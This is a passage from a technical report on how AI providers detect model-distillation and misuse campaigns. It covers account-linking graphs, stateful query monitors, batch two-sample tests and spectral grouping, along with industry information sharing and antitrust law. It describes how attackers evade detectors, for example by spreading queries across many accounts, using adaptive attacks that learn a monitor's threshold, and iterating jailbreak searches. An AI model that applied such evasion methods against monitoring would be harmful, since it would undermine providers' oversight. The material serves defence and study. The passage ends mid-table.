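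Errors also spread through chains of links. If account A shares a card with B, B shares an address with C, and C shares a phone number with D, a simple clustering program groups all four even though A and D have nothing in common. Chance matches do little damage. In the example, about 50,000 unrelated pairs would share both a card and a network block by chance, but only about 200 of those would join an outsider to the actor's network. Hubs, such as a reseller's card or a university's address, are the larger risk because one wrong link between two large groups merges all their members.

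A provider can ignore attributes that too many accounts share, require two unrelated kinds of evidence to link two accounts, or add an account to a cluster only if it is linked to a large share of the accounts already in it. Stricter rules also split real campaigns into separate clusters. For example, Alibaba's two pools might look like two separate actors if few attributes connected them.

Stolen keys need separate treatment because the card and registration details behind them belong to the victim. Anthropic's September report describes a criminal case in which attackers took a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one for about three weeks against other organisations. A graph built on registration records would have linked the victim to the attackers' other accounts or missed the theft. Only the use of the key after the theft is evidence about the thief, so the provider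 should attach that evidence to the key and the dates, not to the whole account.

When a relay operator opens and pays for the accounts, payment and registration records can identify only the operator, not the labs that may be sending requests through them.

### What social networks learned about groups

Social networks faced a similar problem a decade earlier, when sellers of fake popularity controlled thousands of accounts that each looked ordinary. Three detectors from that period are still useful models. Each works on a graph with two kinds of nodes, accounts and the things they act on, such as pages or addresses.

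Alex Beutel and colleagues built CopyCatch for Facebook to find groups of users who liked the same pages at about the same times (*CopyCatch: Stopping Group Attacks by Spotting Lockstep Behavior in Social Networks*, 2013). Each page has its own time window, so a group may like one page on Monday and another on Thursday, and a user who misses some of the pages can still count as a member. The program starts from a few pages and times, finds the users who fit, adjusts the windows to fit those users better, and repeats. Facebook was running it on a graph of over a billion users and billions of likes. Beutel and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how many likes a group can produce without forming such a pattern.

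SynchroTrap, a program described in Qiang Cao and colleagues' *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (2014), compares accounts in pairs. Two actions match if they concern the same object, such as a page or a network address, and happen close together in time. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matching actions divided by all their distinct actions, and the program clusters accounts that stay similar over time. In one month at Facebook and Instagram, it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts in total. By the companies' own checks, at least 99% of the accounts it flagged were malicious.

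Fraudsters can disguise their accounts by also liking popular pages or following celebrities. *FRAUDAR: Bounding Graph Fraud in the Face of Camouflage* (Bryan Hooi and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm designed to withstand this. Fraudar gives less weight to edges that lead to popular objects. It then repeatedly deletes the node that adds least to the total suspicion and keeps the densest group found along the way. This group is guaranteed to be at least half as dense as the best possible one, and extra edges from the fraudsters to honest objects do not lower its density. On a Twitter graph with 1.47 billion edges, Fraudar picked out more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had posted tweets showing that they used follower-selling services.

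An AI provider can apply these methods by replacing the pages with payment cards, network blocks or phone numbers. Fraudar's treatment of popular objects has the same effect as calculating *u* separately for each value. Its resistance to disguise is relevant to relays because mixing in unrelated requests makes a relay's traffic look more normal but doesn't remove the cards and addresses its accounts already share.

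The main difference is that fake popularity needs a common target. If a seller uses a thousand accounts to promote one page, they all have to like that page. Accounts that collect training data need no common target, because a collector gains more from a thousand different questions than from the same question asked a thousand times. They may share a subject or the software that drives them, but detecting either takes content or timing data rather than identity records. SynchroTrap's precision doesn't transfer either, because precision depends on how common the wrongdoers are, and Facebook had millions of them. A detector that wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand would flag about 10,000 of the 10 million accounts in the example, so even if it caught all 20,000 of the actor's accounts, a third of its flags would be wrong.

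### The evidence behind Anthropic's attributions

Linking accounts to each other doesn't show who runs them. To identify who was behind the accounts in its February cases, Anthropic used IP address correlation, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, corroboration from partners. The mix of evidence differed between the three labs.

Shared payments and timing linked the DeepSeek accounts to each other, and Anthropic says it then used request metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the lab. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure indicators, and checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product roadmap.

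In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, a match with a named researcher could carry great weight, because an unrelated account would almost never produce it by chance. The weight depends on which field matched, which Anthropic does not specify. The sender supplies some metadata and could enter another person's name. Framing a rival through more than 3 million paid requests would be expensive, so this is an unlikely explanation for the Moonshot case, but the possibility is a reason to want a second kind of evidence. A match with a lab's roadmap is weaker evidence, because labs release models often and heavy traffic before some lab's release would not be much of a coincidence. It is useful mainly as a check on an attribution that has other support. A partner's corroboration adds less weight if the partner started from indicators that Anthropic had sent.

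Anthropic has not explained what its infrastructure indicators were in the MiniMax case, but the September report gives some idea of what the term covers. For an unrelated network of fake dating apps, Anthropic published the operators' web domains, the address of an American proxy server that their requests passed through, and the name of a server that ran the apps. Accounts with different cards and email addresses can still depend on the same proxy or app server.

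By September the company said it was trying to attribute relay accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time, so that it could act against everything the organisation used. The Alibaba case supports this change, because banning the first pool only moved the traffic to the second. Owners of accounts that show signs of unauthorised resale, or of operating from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, may also have to verify their identity or lose access. An identity document is strong evidence for linking accounts, but the provider obtains it mostly for accounts it already suspects, so it is more useful for confirming a cluster than for finding one.

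### Behavioural traces as an extra edge

When an actor uses a separate card and address for each account, the provider has to look for links in what the accounts do. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in a related setting in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, presented at a workshop in July. They considered an organisation with several AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a file system. An attacker targets different agents at different times with prompt injection, which means hiding malicious instructions in text that the agents read. The agents share no memory, but all their traffic passes through one proxy server that records it.

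The method scores how similar two sessions are on three features: the sequence of tool calls and errors, the timing of the calls, and the prompt's writing style, measured by short runs of characters. It then takes a weighted average of the three scores. The weights that worked best on the calibration data were 0.6 for tool use, 0.4 for style and zero for timing.

On a synthetic set of about 2,000 sessions, the method reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning that a random pair of sessions from one campaign scored higher than a random pair from two different campaigns 82% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Scores from detectors that judge each session separately were almost useless for linking sessions, with an AUC of 0.52 at best. This is the paper's most useful result for a provider. An attack classifier's score lacks most of the information about who sent the attack, so a provider that stores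 only the score cannot recover the links later.

The link itself is weak evidence. If the scores of campaign pairs and unrelated pairs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that 1% of unrelated pairs passed would catch about 15% of campaign pairs. Passing it would add about 3.9 bits of evidence, slightly more than a shared client version in the earlier example and far less than a shared card.

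Much of that weight also depends on writing style. In a harder test, Park and colleagues gave each attacker two styles and let different attackers use the same ones, and the AUC dropped to 0.60. Style alone scored 0.27, worse than guessing, because it linked different attackers who wrote alike. Tool use alone scored 0.69. Comparing only attacks with the same type of payload also gave an AUC of 0.60.

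The headline score leaves out honest users because it only compares campaigns with each other. When the team clustered all sessions, people with similar working habits formed groups of their own, and agreement with the true campaigns fell from 0.44 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Park and colleagues therefore recommend their method for ranking cases for an analyst to review, not for blocking anyone. The zero weight for timing applies only to the gaps between tool calls within a session, in synthetic data, and not to whether several keys take turns.

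### Links that no single company can see

According to eSecurity Planet, the US advisory of September described traffic that ran through the developers' own APIs, cloud companies, relays and aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface. If two accounts at one provider and two at another use the same payment card, neither provider can see that all four are linked.

Published reports have helped companies link activity on their services to the same actor. Anthropic published a report on an influence operation in 2025, and OpenAI recognised the actor as one it had disrupted the year before under the name "A2Z" (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Publication worked in that case because the operation was already over. It is a poor way to share details of accounts that are still active, since the operators can read the report too.

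The large American developers share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an information-sharing agreement that covers weaknesses in models, dangerous capabilities, and threats. Information about threats can include suspected actors and technical indicators. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and other material, and the Forum planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership. The update gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many accounts anyone has found this way.

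It is less clear whether the members share much about distillation. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief published a week after the update, describes common methods, such as asking a model to grade answers and explain its grading, and warns that honest users do all of these things too. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it took part; the other two and the Forum declined to comment. Anthropic had already said in February that it was sending technical indicators to other labs, cloud providers and authorities. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from a policy institute, calls this sharing ad hoc. It proposes a permanent framework led by the National Institute of Standards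 and Technology (NIST), with confidential channels that smaller providers and aggregators could join.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

A provider may want to check whether a rival has seen the same card or IP address without handing over its customer list. Hashing the entries offers little protection, because the same input always gives the same hash. IPv4, the older and still common format, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, so the recipient could hash all of them and match the results to the shared entries.

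Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that avoids this. In a common version, each company hashes its identifiers and then scrambles the results with a secret key of its own. The companies exchange the scrambled lists, and each applies its key to the other's list. If *H*(*x*) is the hash of an identifier *x*, and *a* and *b* are the two keys, the calculation rests on the fact that

(*H*(*x*)ᵃ)ᵇ = (*H*(*x*)ᵇ)ᵃ

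An identifier on both lists therefore ends up as the same value whichever company scrambled it first. The companies learn which entries they have in common, and the rest stay unreadable.

The method finds only exact matches, so two providers will not match a card if each stores its own internal reference for it instead of a shared code. An IP address on both lists may belong to a popular VPN, and the companies still need an estimate of *u* before they can weight the match. A dishonest participant could also fill its list with guesses to learn who a competitor's customers are. Park and colleagues say their method would need a privacy layer of this kind to work across organisations, but they did not test one.

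Prompts are even harder to share. A hash of a prompt changes completely if the sender changes one word, so it identifies only exact copies. Sharing the text would let companies match reworded prompts, but it would also expose people whose requests passed through a relay, some of them without their knowledge. Lists of identifiers are sensitive too. Under EU data-protection law, hashing an email address doesn't by itself make it anonymous, and a company needs a legal basis for sharing it. Preventing fraud can be one, but the company has to weigh it against the interests of the people concerned, some of whom will be innocent.

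### Competition law

Companies that sell similar products take a legal risk when they share information about customers. Agreeing to refuse the same customers can amount to an unlawful boycott, and sharing information without such an agreement may still reveal volumes or prices. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says their statement made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices, and that this gap has made AI firms cautious. In 2015 Congress passed a law protecting some cyber-security sharing, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says the law does not cover the new risks from AI.

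Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, described the effect in testimony to a House subcommittee in June. Just Security quotes him saying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. His testimony suggests that the sharing is narrower than the announcements imply, but the article goes too far in concluding that American companies "are not collaborating" against distillation, given what OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed.

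A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July would protect companies that share information or help each other against certain AI security risks. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and limit other uses of what they received. Just Security's article supports the bill and discloses that its writers' institute advised the sponsors. The bill would also protect coordinated delays in releasing models, which are much more contentious than exchanging card numbers. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that the Trump administration had used that term for the industry's request for a broad exemption. That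 request concerned a joint slowdown of development, so the criticism doesn't necessarily extend to a narrow rule for sharing indicators.

Another House bill, announced in October, would have NIST write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from legitimate sharing. The July bill names the same four countries in its protection for work against distillation. This condition is awkward for a provider because indicators are most useful early in an investigation, before anyone knows whether the accounts belong to a lab in one of those countries or to an ordinary reseller elsewhere.

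## Spotting a step-by-step search for weak points in the stream of queries

If an actor pays for each account separately and hides its network addresses, the provider can still examine the requests. Someone looking for a way past a safeguard rarely finds one on the first attempt, so they send a request, see whether the model refuses, change something and try again. Because each request builds on the answers to earlier ones, the requests tend to resemble each other more than requests from unrelated customers do.

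A classifier that checks one message at a time misses this trail. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that research that year found automated search can defeat even the strongest such classifiers. Stateful detection instead compares each request with a history of earlier ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes its four parts: the model to protect, a method for turning each query into features, a store of past queries, and a threshold for how similar two queries may be.

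### A memory for each account

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, programs that give a picture a label such as "dog". An attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel a picture by changing it in ways a person would hardly notice. An attacker who cannot see inside the classifier has to find these changes by trial and error, which usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first defence that used the history of queries to detect such attacks. It works as follows:

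1. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each new image into 256 numbers. Its training teaches it to give similar numbers to an image and a rotated or brightened copy.
2. The program finds the 50 most similar images that the same user has already sent.
3. It averages the distances between the new image and these 50 neighbours.
4. If the average is below a threshold, it reports an attack and clears the user's history. The provider can then cancel the account.

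If *E*(*q*) is the encoded form of the new query and *q*₁ to *q*₅₀ are its neighbours, the score is

*d*(*q*) = (‖*E*(*q*) − *E*(*q*₁)‖ + … + ‖*E*(*q*) − *E*(*q*₅₀)‖) / 50

The team set the threshold so that the program would flag 0.1% of ordinary images sent in random order. It then ran two known attacks. One needed about 14,700 queries to produce a misleading image and set off 288 alarms, while the other needed about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks always succeeded, but an attacker who lost an account at each alarm would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one image. The best attack the team could devise against its own defence still set off 97 alarms on average.

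Both known attacks set off about one alarm for every 51 queries. The test could not have raised an alarm sooner, because it needs 50 earlier images to compare with. An account that sends fewer than 51 queries while the memory lasts therefore never sets off an alarm, however similar its queries are. In the OpenAI case, the average user sent about four matching requests in two days, so a separate memory for each account would have held too little to compare.

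Hooda and colleagues mention SEAT, a similar defence against model copying, which can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts. Needing that many would deter a student, but Anthropic's February cases involved about 24,000.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a way to detect misuse of language models by keeping a memory for each user. Their program scores every prompt for harmfulness and keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious ones. A language model then judges from these prompts together whether the user is misusing the service. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC (where 0.5 is guessing) rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. With a smaller model that the team trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Precision still fell when harmful prompts made up a small part of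 a user's history. The experiment also assumed that the provider could trace all the queries to one user, which it cannot do when a campaign uses many accounts.

### One memory for all accounts

Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, designed for image classifiers, removes that assumption. It compares each query with everyone's recent queries, so it doesn't matter which account sent them. To make this fast enough, it reduces each image to a short fingerprint:

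1. It rounds the pixel values, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. It lays the pixels out in a row and takes every run of, for example, 20 values. A small image yields about 3,000 overlapping runs.
3. It hashes each run together with a secret random value, so that an attacker cannot predict the result.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint.
5. If the fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one, it flags the query.

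A small change to the image affects only a few runs, so most of the 50 hashes stay the same. The program looks up each hash in an index and finds the earlier query that matches the most hashes. Look-up time hardly depends on how many queries are stored.

Blacklight detected every attack in the main tests, most of them within two to seven queries, and flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. In a comparison on small images, it flagged between 69% and nearly 100% of the queries in an attack, depending on the attack method, while the 2019 defence flagged less than 2%. When the service rejected flagged queries but the attacker carried on, no attack succeeded against Blacklight within 100,000 queries, while between 78% and 100% succeeded against the 2019 defence.

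This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older defence. One alarm per 51 queries is a rate of just under 2%, so the low figure comes mainly from clearing the memory after each alarm. Clearing it makes sense if cancelling the account ends the attack, but if the attacker can continue from another account, the provider needs to keep the first account's queries.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% of the time against PIHA, a similar system. The researchers attribute this to the systems comparing each query only with its single closest match, and to each rejection revealing something about the threshold. Their defence joins similar queries into a graph and evaluates the whole graph. Attacks against it succeeded 4.08% of the time, and it wrongly flagged 0.04% of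 ordinary queries, but it needed about 20 queries to detect an attack, compared with about five for the other two. The low success rate was reported by the defence's own designers, as was Blacklight's rate of zero in 2020, so it is best treated as provisional.

Chen and colleagues suggested that a provider delay cancelling an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered detection. The drawback is that the attacker gets some more answers in the meantime.

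Changing the threshold does not solve the problem either. Hooda and colleagues proved an upper limit on the share of attack queries that a stateful defence can detect. The limit falls when the provider allows fewer false alarms or when the attacker's queries are further apart. It rises when ordinary queries are more varied, because the provider can then treat less similar queries as suspicious. In their experiments with Blacklight and PIHA, catching more attack queries always meant flagging more honest ones.

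This last result matters for language models because products with a built-in prompt send far more near-copies than people submitting photographs do. A false-alarm rate measured on varied pictures is therefore a poor guide to how often the detector would flag such products.

### Finding near matches among a billion requests

Sharing the memory makes it much larger. Blacklight's fingerprints take 1,600 bytes each, so a billion requests a day would fill 1.6 TB a day, which is affordable. Its exact hashes work poorly on text, though, because they find copied passages but miss reworded questions. To find those, a provider has to compare embeddings, which an ordinary index cannot match because two similar embeddings are almost never identical.

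A processor making 100 million comparisons a second would take about 160 years to compare all 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs of requests from one day. A provider could divide the work among many faster chips, but comparing each new day's requests with those from the previous 30 days takes another 3 × 10¹⁹ comparisons, 60 times as many.

Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of this work. Unlike an ordinary hash, a locality-sensitive hash is likely to be the same for similar inputs, so the provider can group requests by hash and compare only those in the same group.

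One version uses random lines. If each embedding has only two numbers, it is a point on a sheet of paper. Each random line through the origin gives the point one digit, which is 1 if the point lies on one side of the line and 0 if it lies on the other. Three lines give a three-digit code. In this example, the digit is 1 if the expression at the top of the column is positive.

| Request | Embedding (*a*, *b*) | *a* | *a* + *b* | 2*a* − *b* | Code |
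|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I reset my router?" | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 111 |
| "My router needs a reset, what do I do?" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 111 |
| "Write a poem about autumn" | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.2 | −2.0 | 010 |

The program puts the two questions about routers in the same group and never compares either of them with the poem. The chance that a random line separates two points is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The router questions are 13 degrees apart, so three random lines would give them the same code about 80% of the time. The first question and the poem are 103 degrees apart and would share a code about 8% of the time.

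With real embeddings, the provider uses longer codes to keep unrelated requests apart, and several codes per request so that similar ones get more than one chance to meet. If each code has *b* digits, each request has *L* codes, and *p* is the chance that one digit agrees, two requests share at least one code with probability

1 − (1 − *pᵇ*)ᴸ

With 100 codes of 30 digits each, two rewordings 20 degrees apart would share at least one code about 95% of the time. Two unrelated requests, at 90 degrees, would share one about once in 11 million, which leaves roughly 47 billion of the original 5 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. The codes take up about 400 bytes per request.

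The saving is smaller in practice because many honest requests are about related subjects. If one pair in a thousand were 60 degrees apart, those pairs alone would add about 260 billion comparisons. Hashing also cannot distinguish a campaign from benign coordination, since both produce matching codes.

Comparing individual requests for similarity can also miss related ones. The lab in Anthropic's report that sent over twelve thousand requests used a different technique in each. Such requests may have no close neighbours, even if they share a purpose and are unusual as a group.

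### Testing a whole window of traffic

In batch-level monitoring, the provider takes a window of traffic, such as the last 1,500 requests from a group of accounts, and uses a two-sample test to check whether it could plausibly have come from the same distribution as past benign traffic. This can detect a campaign even when no single request looks suspicious, and it doesn't require examples of earlier attacks.

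A common measure for such a test is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar requests are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples. If *x* and *x*′ are two different benign requests, *y* and *y*′ are two different requests from the window, and *k* measures the similarity of two embeddings, then

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

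A common choice for *k* is exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. If both samples come from the same source, the three averages are nearly equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 among the benign requests, 0.36 among those in the window, and 0.31 between the two samples. The result is then 0.30 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.04. Whether 0.04 is unusual depends on how much ordinary windows differ from each other.

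Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, built a detector of this kind for attempts to copy a language model. They measured the MMD between 1,000 pairs of benign batches and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. For each new window of 1,500 queries, the detector calculates the MMD against 20 benign batches and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

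The team tested it on 14 combinations of attack and normal queries. They also mixed the two kinds to imitate an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts or hides them among ordinary ones. The results below include two older methods that the team adapted to the same windows. The Mahalanobis method scores each query by its distance from typical benign ones, and PRADA is an early detector of model copying.

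| Method | False alarms on benign windows | Caught at 5% attack queries | Caught at 10% | Caught at 25% | Caught at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis method catches more at 5%, but raises nearly 50 times as many false alarms. A threshold set at 95% would normally produce 5% false alarms, so MMD's 0.3% is surprisingly low, probably because averaging over 20 batches smooths out the chance differences in single comparisons.

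The steep drop between 10% and 5% follows from the mathematics of dilution. MMD is the distance between the average positions of two samples, in a space that *k* defines. If a share *ρ* of the window comes from a campaign and the rest is ordinary, the window's average moves only that share of the way from the benign average to the campaign's. Squaring the distance gives

MMD² of the mixed window = *ρ*² × MMD² of the campaign alone

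When the campaign's share is 5%, the signal is 1/400 of its full strength. Random variation in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to window size, so detecting a campaign with half the share takes a window about four times as large.

This seriously limits a test on all of a provider's traffic. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day would make up 0.3% of a billion daily requests. By this rule, catching it 59% of the time would take windows of about 420,000 requests. Catching a campaign that made up one request in 10,000 equally often would take windows of about 375 million, more than a third of a day's traffic. With samples that large, the test would also flag exam seasons and product launches, since it detects any change in what people ask.

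The provider can get better results by choosing windows in which a campaign would make up a large share of the queries. It could test accounts that share a network block or that registered through the same education programme. Spectral group detection goes further and searches for groups of accounts whose questions shift together.

The benign traffic in the experiment was also much simpler than a provider's. Liu and colleagues took normal queries from sources such as film reviews, news articles and medical conversations with a chatbot, and attack queries from sources such as Wikipedia text and medical questions. Some of the combinations nearly amount to testing whether a program can tell Wikipedia from film reviews. An honest new customer with an unusual product could stand out just as clearly as an attacker.

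Even if the 0.3% false-alarm rate held, dividing a billion daily requests into windows of 1,500 would produce about 667,000 windows and 2,000 false alarms a day. Repeated testing also needs corrections, such as sequential tests. Computation is less of a problem, because comparing every window with 20 benign batches takes about 3 × 10¹³ similarity calculations a day, around 16,000 times fewer than comparing all pairs of requests.

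After an alarm about 1,500 requests, an analyst still doesn't know which of them to read. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* addresses this by applying the test to a model's hidden states (the internal activations that Google's probes also use) instead of to separate embeddings. The test learns from the data which features of the activations distinguish the window from an attack-free reference. It returns these features with an anomaly score, so an analyst can look for the requests in which they are strongest.

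On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, this test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features also separated the jailbreaks into two nearly independent groups, one of direct requests and one of requests wrapped in a scaffold of other text. Benign prompts divided the same way, so wrapping alone is not evidence of an attack, and an analyst who saw only that feature would still have to check the content of the requests.

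A provider that uses hidden states has to save them or run the test while the model is answering, because it cannot recover them from stored embeddings. As with Google's probes, the provider also has to start again when the model changes, in this case with a new benign reference.

### Attacks and ordinary traffic both change

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

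The team then retrained the classifier every week, adding new prompts to the training data and treating the classifier's own labels (jailbreak or benign) as correct. Over the whole period, this self-training cut missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% of benign prompts. Nobody had to label anything after the first month, and the results were as good as when people labelled every earlier prompt.

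Self-training works only while new jailbreaks are similar enough to old ones for the classifier to recognise most of them. The dataset makes this easier because it consists of reusable jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and shared, and the team assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. An automated campaign to find failures may change its methods faster.

Piet and colleagues added a method called active monitoring to detect unfamiliar attacks. It separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it, combines the jailbreak with other requests that the model should refuse, and checks whether the model now answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the self-trained classifier, but it found some new kinds that the classifier had missed. It is better suited to alerting analysts to new techniques than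 to blocking requests.

Two-sample tests have a related problem, because ordinary traffic changes too. If a provider never updates its benign reference, it will get more and more false alarms as customers find new uses for the model. If it updates the reference automatically from recent traffic, an undetected campaign becomes part of the reference. Keeping an older reference alongside the recent one would help, since a campaign that grew slowly should still stand out against traffic from before it began, but legitimate changes since then will stand out as well.

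## Finding groups of accounts whose questions shift together

A two-sample test can show that a window of traffic has changed, but not which accounts changed it. Suppose that fifty accounts with no card or address in common all start asking more school mathematics questions in the same week. Even if they never repeat a question or ask anything odd, their questions have all shifted away from ordinary traffic in the same direction. A provider can search its accounts for groups that share such a shift.

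### Why judging accounts one at a time fails

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed one of the first general detectors of model copying, which examines one customer at a time. For each image a customer sends, the detector measures the distance to the nearest earlier image that the model gave the same label. An honest customer's distances should roughly follow a bell curve. Somebody copying the model tends to generate images at controlled distances from each other, which produces spikes in the curve. Once the detector has more than 100 distances, it removes extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic *W*, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes. It raises an alarm if *W* falls below a threshold.

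On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA detected all three attacks tested, after between 120 and 5,560 queries, with no false alarms. On a model that recognizes traffic signs, a threshold low enough to avoid all false alarms missed one attack. A higher threshold caught it but would have raised many false alarms for a driverless car that repeatedly photographs the same sign as it approaches.

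PRADA is also dated. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to copying that uses natural images, because it relies on a malicious account's queries coming from clearly different distributions. When Liu and colleagues ran the original version on language-model queries, it flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms did not distinguish attackers from honest users.

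Even a better detector of this type would have difficulty detecting an actor who spreads queries over accounts that are each as busy as a typical customer's. If 50 accounts share 1,640 queries a week, each sends about 33, and PRADA would need more than three weeks to collect its minimum number of queries from any of them. *FDINet* (2023) reports that both PRADA and SEAT failed to detect copying in tests with batches of 50 queries. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an actor with enough clients can get around PRADA.

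Splitting a campaign also dilutes whatever is unusual about it. One measure of how tightly a set of queries clusters is 1 for unrelated queries and rises as they concentrate on a subject. If a whole campaign has concentration *S* and its queries are divided at random among *K* accounts, each account has a concentration of about

1 + (*S* − 1)/*K*

A campaign with a concentration of 26 would stand out if one account sent all the questions. If the questions were spread across 50 accounts, each account would have a concentration of 1.5, and many honest people with a favourite subject would exceed that.

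Pooling the accounts' queries restores the signal. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) describes an early monitor that estimated how much of a model its users had extracted. After 1,000 queries from each user, its estimate was 28% for one attacker, 51% for three working together and 69% for five. But the provider had to know which users to pool.

### From questions to a matrix

In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) looks for the group using only the questions accounts ask, without knowing which accounts belong to it. Like the dispatcher paper, this is a preprint that Khilar, an independent researcher, wrote alone, so the results below still need confirmation by others.

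The method embeds every query, then condenses each account's queries into a fingerprint using about 300 random waves that run through the embedding space. Each query falls at some point in a wave's cycle. If an account's queries lie close together, they fall at similar points and their contributions add up to a large number, while those of scattered queries mostly cancel out. Long waves detect broad subjects, and short ones near-copies.

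The program compares each fingerprint with ordinary traffic from the four preceding weeks:

*y* = Σ^(−1/2) (*ρ* − *nμ*) / √*n*

Here *ρ* is the account's fingerprint, *n* is its number of queries, *μ* is the average fingerprint of one ordinary query, and Σ describes how much those fingerprints vary. Subtracting *nμ* removes the fingerprint expected from *n* ordinary queries, so an interest in a popular subject doesn't count as unusual. The other terms put busy and quiet accounts, and common and rare subjects, on the same scale.

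A real *y* has hundreds of numbers, and none of them corresponds to a named subject. This invented example has only three numbers. Accounts A, B and C are part of a campaign that collects maths answers, D belongs to a chemistry student, and E belongs to someone who likes to cook.

| Account | Maths | Chemistry | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 0 |
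| E | 0 | 0 | 3 |

To compare two accounts, the program multiplies their numbers subject by subject and adds the results. For A and B this gives 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 4. The results for every pair, including each account paired with itself, form a matrix.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
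| E | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 9 |

The program then uses the matrix's top eigenvector to look for the group of accounts that have the most in common. The eigenvector gives each account *i* a weight *v*ᵢ. These weights make the sum of *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ*M*ᵢⱼ over all entries *M*ᵢⱼ of the matrix as large as possible, given that their squares add up to 1. An account's share of the total is the square of its weight.

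Here D has 96% of the total because of the 36 where its row meets its own column. The 36 only shows that D asks about chemistry a lot, so the program has found the customer most focused on one subject and missed the campaign.

Hollowing corrects this by setting each account's entry with itself to zero and dividing every other entry by the product of the lengths of the two accounts' rows of numbers. A and B both have length √5, so their entry becomes 4/5, or 0.8. The new entries depend on whether two accounts lean the same way, regardless of how far each one leans.

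| | A | B | C | D | E |
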